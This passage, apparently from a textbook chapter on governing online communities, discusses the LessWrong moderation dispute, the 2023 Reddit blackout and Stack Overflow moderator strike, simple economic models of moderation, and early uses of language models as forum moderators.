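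Davis proposed relying on bans by individual authors. Eight people had already banned Achmiz from their posts, and the software enforced those bans whether he approved or not. Davis thinks the moderators should have publicised this feature before they banned anyone from the whole site, and at least one experienced member commented under Davis's reply that he had not known it existed. Davis thinks authors should be free to exclude people and others should be free to criticise them for it, so he defends Achmiz's right to complain about such bans in his own space on the site.

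Davis also finds the complaint about veiled contempt inconsistent. Moderators objected to Achmiz because he did not state his negative judgements openly, but when Davis openly described some authors' demands as "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language could get him banned. Davis infers that the real offence is to think badly of the wrong people. A less cynical reading is that the moderators want critics to state their disagreement plainly and without scorn, which would be a consistent norm, though not an easy one to follow.

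### The moderators' answers

Several people connected with the site replied under Davis's essay. Habryka denied that he objected to Achmiz for hurting people's feelings. Vaniver, a member of Lightcone's board, wrote that a forum for finding the truth also has to keep people taking part. He cited the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in seventeenth-century London, whose members in his view took manners seriously because they wanted people to keep attending meetings and supplying data. In his account, the moderators see harm in some effects of criticism that Davis and Achmiz consider harmless. Davis answered that the Royal Society succeeded because its members tested claims by experiment and refused to take anyone's word for them.

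Vaniver agreed that it is good for authors to welcome criticism, but he doubted that demanding this attitude would produce it, and thought Achmiz had not made it more common. Sabien objected to the idea that Achmiz and Davis stood for rigour while their opponents stood for something else. He had often found Achmiz's comments illogical, and thought many other members defended high standards better.

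Anna Salamon, whose writing had encouraged the revival of LessWrong in 2017, supported the moderators' authority but would have decided differently. Achmiz's comments had made her feel safer in some discussions, and she had found it useful to imagine his objections while drafting her posts. But she accepted that the moderators had tried hard to find another solution, and that a forum cannot keep using more of its moderators' time and morale than it has.

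### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence could settle them or at least narrow them.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Did Achmiz drive authors away? | How often authors posted before and after he commented on their work, and a survey that includes people who left |
| Did a few people dominate the votes deep in threads? | The site's voting records, with names removed |
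| Would bans by individual authors have been enough? | A trial in which moderators told every author about the feature |
| Did the site-wide ban improve the forum? | The number of posts, and of errors that nobody corrected, before and after August 2025 |

So far, the evidence of the ban's effects is mainly individual impressions. Under Davis's reply, one member wrote that they commented more now that Achmiz could not make them regret it. Jessica Taylor, who had valued his criticisms, said she got less from the site than a year earlier, though she was not sure how much of that was due to the ban.

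Better data would not fully settle whether to ban Achmiz. Suppose the forum would have 80 posts a month with him, ten of them with serious errors that nobody corrects, and 100 posts a month without him, 20 of them with such errors. Banning him would then add ten sound posts a month and ten with uncorrected errors. Two members could accept these figures and still disagree about the ban, because they disagree about whether an uncorrected error does more harm than a sound post does good.

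Theories of enforcement cannot show which of the two norms is better, because the deterrence condition does not depend on whether a norm is good. A moderator could use the same bans to make authors answer every reasonable question or to make critics stop asking. Punishment can stabilise a harmful norm as easily as a useful one. In the battle of the sexes game, both shared norms are equilibria, and switching from one to the other always makes somebody worse off.

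The game also doesn't identify who should choose the norm. Davis thinks that Habryka inherited an institution that belongs equally to members who were there before him. Habryka thinks the decision should rest with someone others can hold responsible for how the site turns out. Vaniver suggested that people who want such different cultures should have separate websites, but Davis wants to share one. If each side gets 2 from its own norm on its own site, separation is better than an average of 1.5 on a shared site only if losing the other side's company lowers each side's payoff by less than 0.5. Vaniver and Davis may disagree because they value that company differently.

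Theory can help estimate how much work each norm would take to enforce. Moderators can recognise an open insult in seconds, but to enforce a norm about the implied meaning of polite questions, they have to read long threads and argue about interpretation. At Habryka's rate of 100 hours a year for one member, a moderator working 2,000 hours a year could supervise only 20 such members. Salamon thought a forum might have to give up an ambition because it lacked the resources for the moderation it required, and she wanted the moderators to say publicly whether LessWrong had done so.

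## The 2023 moderator strikes on Reddit and Stack Overflow

Oliver Habryka moderates LessWrong as part of his job, but most large forums rely on volunteers, who give their time and effort, have their own aims, and can stop working. In the summer of 2023, moderators of Reddit and Stack Overflow, two of the largest discussion sites on the Web, went on strike. Reddit's moderators objected to new charges for access to the site's data. Moderators of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, objected to limits on removing answers they suspected were AI-generated.

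### Why people moderate without pay

Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor used private logs of moderators' actions to estimate in 2022 that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At about $20 an hour, the median US wage for comparable work, that work was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The true figure is probably higher, because logs of removals and bans miss much of the discussion behind them.

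Even so, only 58 full-time employees could do 466 hours of work in a day, and Reddit could have afforded them. But they could not have known the local rules of 100,000 communities. The digital-rights group EFF argues that paid moderators typically judge posts out of context, by rules that keep changing, and have no connection to the community. Members already know their community and care what happens to it.

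Even members who care about a forum may leave moderating it to others (second-order free-riding). Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Governing online goods*, note that watching for violations and punishing them takes emotional labour and usually goes unthanked. Volunteers therefore usually need some private reward, such as status, the company of other moderators or the power to shape a place they like. The site gets their work for free as long as it does not spoil that reward. But the people who most enjoy power over a forum may not be the ones its members would choose as moderators.

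### The Reddit blackout

Reddit's application programming interface (API) lets outside software read the site and post to it. Reddit had no official app until 2016, and many people used independent ones. In April 2023 the company announced that it would charge heavy users of the API from 1 July, to stop AI companies from taking its text for free. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), the price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests, and the most popular independent app, Apollo, had about 900,000 daily users. Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year, or $22 per daily user, and decided to close the app.

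Reddit promised that moderation tools and bots could still use the API for free. But many moderators worked in the independent apps, as the researcher Sarah Gilbert pointed out in Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023). Suppose a moderator works five hours a week and can judge a post in 20 seconds with her app. If the official app takes 30 seconds, she judges 600 posts a week instead of 900. Her chance of catching a given violation falls by a third, so the penalty has to rise by half to deter as much as before.

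On Monday 12 June, moderators began to make their subreddits private, which shut out everyone except approved members. *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (Morris, 2023) reports that nearly 7,200 had gone dark by mid-morning. The number reached nearly 9,000 during the week, including communities with tens of millions of subscribers. The organisers had planned a 48-hour protest, but many moderators extended it after somebody leaked a memo from Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman. He wrote that the company had seen no significant effect on revenue and that "this one will pass as well" (Morris, 2023). More than 6,000 subreddits were still dark on Wednesday and more than 4,000 on Friday.

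Huffman then said that the closed subreddits would not stay offline indefinitely, even if Reddit had to find new moderators. Most teams reopened. Some protested in other ways, such as by labelling their subreddits "not safe for work", which stopped Reddit from showing advertisements there. The moderators of r/Art reopened it but allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Reddit replaced some of the moderators who held out. Techdirt's *Reddit Kicks Out Protesting Mods* (2023) reports that Reddit was still removing protesters in late July, including the r/malefashionadvice team. The charges took effect on schedule and Apollo closed. The only concessions were exemptions that Reddit had announced before the blackout began, such as one for non-commercial apps for disabled users.

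### The strike as a collective-action problem

Cheaper access would have helped every moderator who used the apps, whether or not she had joined the protest. Closing a subreddit immediately deprived its members and moderators of something they valued, and one subreddit among 9,000 added little to the pressure on the company. A moderator who thought only of her own community would therefore have left the strike to others. That so many joined suggests that they cared about more than their own communities, but closing for two days was also a small contribution, much smaller than closing indefinitely, and a public tracker showed who was taking part.

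The threat of replacement made it even harder for moderators to keep their subreddits closed. Suppose Reddit can replace the moderators of 100 closed subreddits a week and picks the subreddits at random. With 6,000 closed, each team has a 1.7% chance of losing its position that week. With 500 closed, the chance is 20%, and with 100 it is 100%. Each team that reopens its subreddit raises the risk for those still on strike, so a strike that begins to shrink is likely to collapse. In practice, Reddit concentrated on large subreddits, where each replacement restored the most traffic.

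Moderators were also unusually easy to deter. Nobody can close a subreddit secretly, so detection was certain, and the penalty was losing a community that a moderator might have spent years building. The threat was therefore strongest for the moderators who cared most about their communities. A striker who was removed also gained nothing, because the subreddit reopened under someone else and its closure no longer hurt the company.

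In 2024 Reddit took away moderators' main means of protest by requiring them to get staff permission before making a public subreddit private or labelling it "not safe for work". The Express Tribune's *Reddit's new restrictions limit subreddits’ ability to protest* reports that staff review requests within 24 hours, and that approval is automatic for communities with fewer than 5,000 members or less than 30 days old. Laura Nestler, a Reddit vice-president, said that people had used the old settings to "break the platform".

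By then Reddit was also selling its text to AI developers. Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible* mentions a deal reportedly worth about $60 million a year, nearly 18 times Li and colleagues' estimate of the value of the moderators' labour. During the protest, the analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by the journalism review CJR, had said that users had created the data Reddit wanted AI companies to pay for, and that unpaid moderators had supervised their work.

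The free access that Reddit promised moderation bots in 2023 is now ending too. On 30 September 2026, Reddit announced that it would close the public API in March 2027 and move bots to its own Developer Platform. In August it had still said it would "continue to support limited public API access", according to Rijo (2026), *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*. Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, reports that the developers of more than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move. Reddit offers $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move, but its $1 million fund covers only 1,000 apps. Moderators left hundreds of critical comments under the announcement, but they could no longer respond with a blackout without approval from Reddit's staff.

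### Stack Overflow and the price of a plausible answer

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a week Stack Overflow's moderators had banned answers written with it. They explained that these answers were wrong too often, looked good even when they were wrong, and were very easy to produce. Members had already posted thousands of these answers. Finding a mistake often required a careful reading by someone who knew the subject, and the volunteers who checked answers could not keep up.

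Suppose 100 experts each spend half an hour a day checking answers, and each check takes ten minutes. Together they can check 300 answers a day. If a plausible answer takes half an hour to write, writing 300 takes 150 hours. If a program cuts the writing time to a minute, one person can produce 300 in five hours. Habryka complained of a similar imbalance between critics and authors on LessWrong, but a critic there still had to think of each question.

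In Grimmelmann's terms, the effort of writing an answer had been a form of pricing that nobody had to administer. It kept out people who did not know the subject, because they could seldom write an answer that looked right. Stack Overflow also gives the author of an answer ten reputation points for each up-vote and takes away two for each down-vote, so a wrong answer gains points overall if it gets more than one up-vote for every five down-votes. When answers took half an hour to write, few people would have bothered to collect points this way.

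The ban made checking quicker. Only an expert can tell whether an answer is correct, but a moderator can often guess from its style, or from how fast its author is posting, whether a program wrote it, though she will sometimes be wrong. At the end of May 2023, the company that owns the site told moderators to stop removing answers or suspending people on such grounds in nearly all cases. It said that the detection programs some moderators used had an alarmingly high rate of false positives, and that suspensions of people with little or no history on the site had risen sharply. It feared that moderators were driving away genuine newcomers.

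The company's fear of punishing innocent people was reasonable. If a detector flags 90% of machine-written answers and 10% of human ones, and a tenth of all answers are machine-written, half of the answers it flags were written by people. The strikers replied that they knew detectors were unreliable and did not depend on them alone. They also complained that the company's private instructions were stricter than the published version, and they thought its remedy had reduced the chance of catching real offenders almost to zero. Each side was also harmed by a different mistake, since the company loses a customer when a newcomer is wrongly suspended, while the volunteers have more work when a bad answer stays up.

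The strike began on 5 June 2023. Moderators and other active members stopped handling reports and closing poor questions, and volunteers turned off their anti-spam bots. The company said 11% of moderators across its network of sites had stopped work. After negotiating with the strikers' representatives, it agreed that moderators could again remove machine-written posts under agreed standards of evidence. The strike ended in August, although *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) dates the strike itself to that month.

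The Stack Overflow strikers had some advantages over Reddit's. They had only several hundred moderators to organise, and members had elected those moderators. They withheld their work instead of closing the site, so the company could not end the strike by changing a setting. Replacement moderators would have needed technical knowledge and the voters' trust. But the company could also give way at little expense, whereas the Reddit protesters were asking Reddit to give up revenue, and better organisation might not have won that.

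The ban outlasted the strike, but the site has shrunk. Members asked around 100,000 questions a month when ChatGPT appeared and a few thousand by the end of 2025, as programmers took their questions to AI systems instead. An answer in a private chat, unlike one on Stack Overflow, helps only the person who asked. In 2024 the company agreed to supply its content to OpenAI, and it suspended some members who defaced their own answers in protest. The original argument for the ban has weakened, because AI systems in 2026 make far fewer programming mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2022, though the remaining mistakes may take an expert just as long to find.

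### When moderators' aims differ from the members'

Moderators who can resist a company can also resist their own members. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that democratic organisations come under the control of a small elite as they grow. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill found support for this in a study of 683 wikis. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and existing administrators undid more of experienced contributors' work. Frey and colleagues cite a similar finding from servers of the game Minecraft, where administrators' power increased with the size of the community.

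Administrators may stay in charge because nobody else wants the job, and a growing wiki may need stricter editing. But a moderator who values control has a reason not to recruit help. A second moderator would double the number of posts the two could check, which benefits the members, but would also halve the first one's influence. She may therefore prefer to run the forum alone, even if she cannot supervise it adequately.

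An extreme case occurred in November 2025 in r/Art, which has over 22 million members. A moderator banned an artist for mentioning prints of his work. When members protested, one moderator removed all the others and locked the forum, according to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*. Reddit's staff had to unlock it, and a new team reversed the ban along with others it considered unfair. Only Reddit's employees can remove a subreddit's top moderator, so these members depended on the same power that Reddit had used to break the 2023 protest. During that protest, Huffman suggested that users might vote moderators out, but an employee soon told moderators that Reddit had no plans for such a tool, according to The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears*.

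Reddit has instead been phasing in a limit on how many large communities one person can moderate. Since March 2026, the maximum has been five with more than 100,000 weekly visitors each, which affects fewer than 0.1% of active moderators. Supporters quoted in Ars Technica's *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* thought a few "power mods" had too much influence. The limit also makes it harder for a few people to close many large subreddits at once. It would not have helped r/Art, where one moderator did the damage in a single forum.

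Even moderators who don't want power may spend their time where it does the least good. *Moderated Online Communities and User-Generated Content* (Chen, Xu and Whinston, 2009) models a forum with two kinds of commenter. Dedicated commenters always do their best, though only some of their comments are useful. Opportunists want readers, and try to write something useful only if it will attract enough of them to be worth the effort. A moderator checks some comments immediately. The ones she finds useful get the maximum readership, and the ones she finds worthless get none. Readership of the unchecked comments depends on the commenter's reputation, which is good if their last comment was useful and bad if it was not.

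Let α be the chance of an immediate check, c the cost of effort, and V₁ and V₀ the value of having a good or a bad reputation. An opportunist makes the effort if

α + δ(V₁ − V₀) ≥ c

Suppose half of the commenters are dedicated, half of their comments are useful, δ is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The moderator can then keep opportunists working by immediately checking about 32% of comments. Without reputations, the moderator would have to check 50%.

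If moderators check people with bad reputations more closely, those people may post a larger share of useful comments than people with good reputations. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, c is 0.25, and the moderator immediately checks half of the comments by people with bad reputations and none of the others. Opportunists work hard while their reputation is bad and stop as soon as it is good, so 75% of comments by people with bad reputations are useful, compared with 25% of comments by people with good ones.

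Chen and colleagues conclude that when checking takes effort, a forum should either check everyone equally or check only people with bad reputations. If policies are judged by the worst stable outcome each allows, the forum should never focus its checks on people with good reputations. Volunteer moderators may focus on them anyway, because good writers are more pleasant to read. Chen and colleagues note that nobody on Slashdot directly controls which comments moderators check.

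### How revenue affects what a site removes

In a 2022 paper, Yi Liu, Pinar Yildirim and John Zhang modelled how a site's source of revenue affects its owner's decisions about moderation. In their model, a site funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but removes less when it does. The owner of an advertising site wants as many people as possible to stay, while the owner of a subscription site can profit from pleasing a smaller group more.

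For example, suppose a site has 1,000 members who would each pay $10 a month. Removing angry political posts would drive away 100 of them but make the site worth $12 a month to each of the rest. If the site charged subscribers the most they would pay, removing the posts would raise its monthly income from $10,000 to $10,800, so it would remove them. If it instead earned $5 a month per member from advertising, removing the posts would cut its income from $5,000 to $4,500, so it would keep them. Liu and colleagues also found that better moderation technology always benefits a subscription site but not necessarily an advertising one, so advertising sites may have less reason to develop it.

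Reddit makes most of its money from advertising and also sells its text. Both give it reasons to keep subreddits open and to control automated access to them. Huffman said in October 2026 that the latest restrictions on access would improve users' experience, help the advertising business and stop bots from copying the site's data. The blogger Nick Heer, who quotes this in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026), believed two of the three reasons. Moderators can share an owner's interest in keeping out spam and still be worse off when the owner shuts down the tools they use.

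### Language models as moderators

Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, could reduce the work of moderation as much as they have reduced the work of posting. Some of the evidence comes from simulations in which every participant is a model. In *Scalable Evaluation of Online Facilitation Strategies via Synthetic Simulation of Discussions*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) had models argue as ordinary members, trolls and defenders of the community, while another model tried to keep the discussion civil. Other models rated the toxicity of each comment from 1 to 5.

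A moderator given only basic instructions to keep the discussion civil lowered estimated toxicity at the start from about 2.2 to 1.7. Detailed instructions based on manuals for human facilitators did little better overall, although with them toxicity fell faster as the discussion went on. The moderators intervened at almost every opportunity, despite instructions to do so only when necessary. The simulated members tolerated this, but people usually become irritated, so the simulation probably makes constant intervention look better than it is. The simulation also used open models from 2024, which are much weaker than those of 2026.

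Trials with people have been less encouraging. Tsirmpas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cho and colleagues in which language models joined discussions between people. The models gave specific and fair feedback but struggled to make anyone more respectful or cooperative. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, a 2025 survey by Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, reports that language models can reliably label politeness, disagreement and toxicity, but have trouble with irony, humour and judging a discussion as a whole.

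Reddit is already using language models to enforce rules. Rules Hub, announced in August 2026, uses one to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule, which AutoModerator cannot do. Moderators write the rules, try them on old posts, and choose whether the program flags or removes suspected violations. Reddit tested it with moderators from over 700 communities but does not yet consider it ready to replace the existing tools in larger or more complicated ones (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Constantin reports that new communities, and those that have never used AutoModerator, can no longer use it to remove posts, and that some moderators expect to ban more people as a result. If Rules Hub works well, Reddit will depend less on its volunteers, and a strike would do it less harm.
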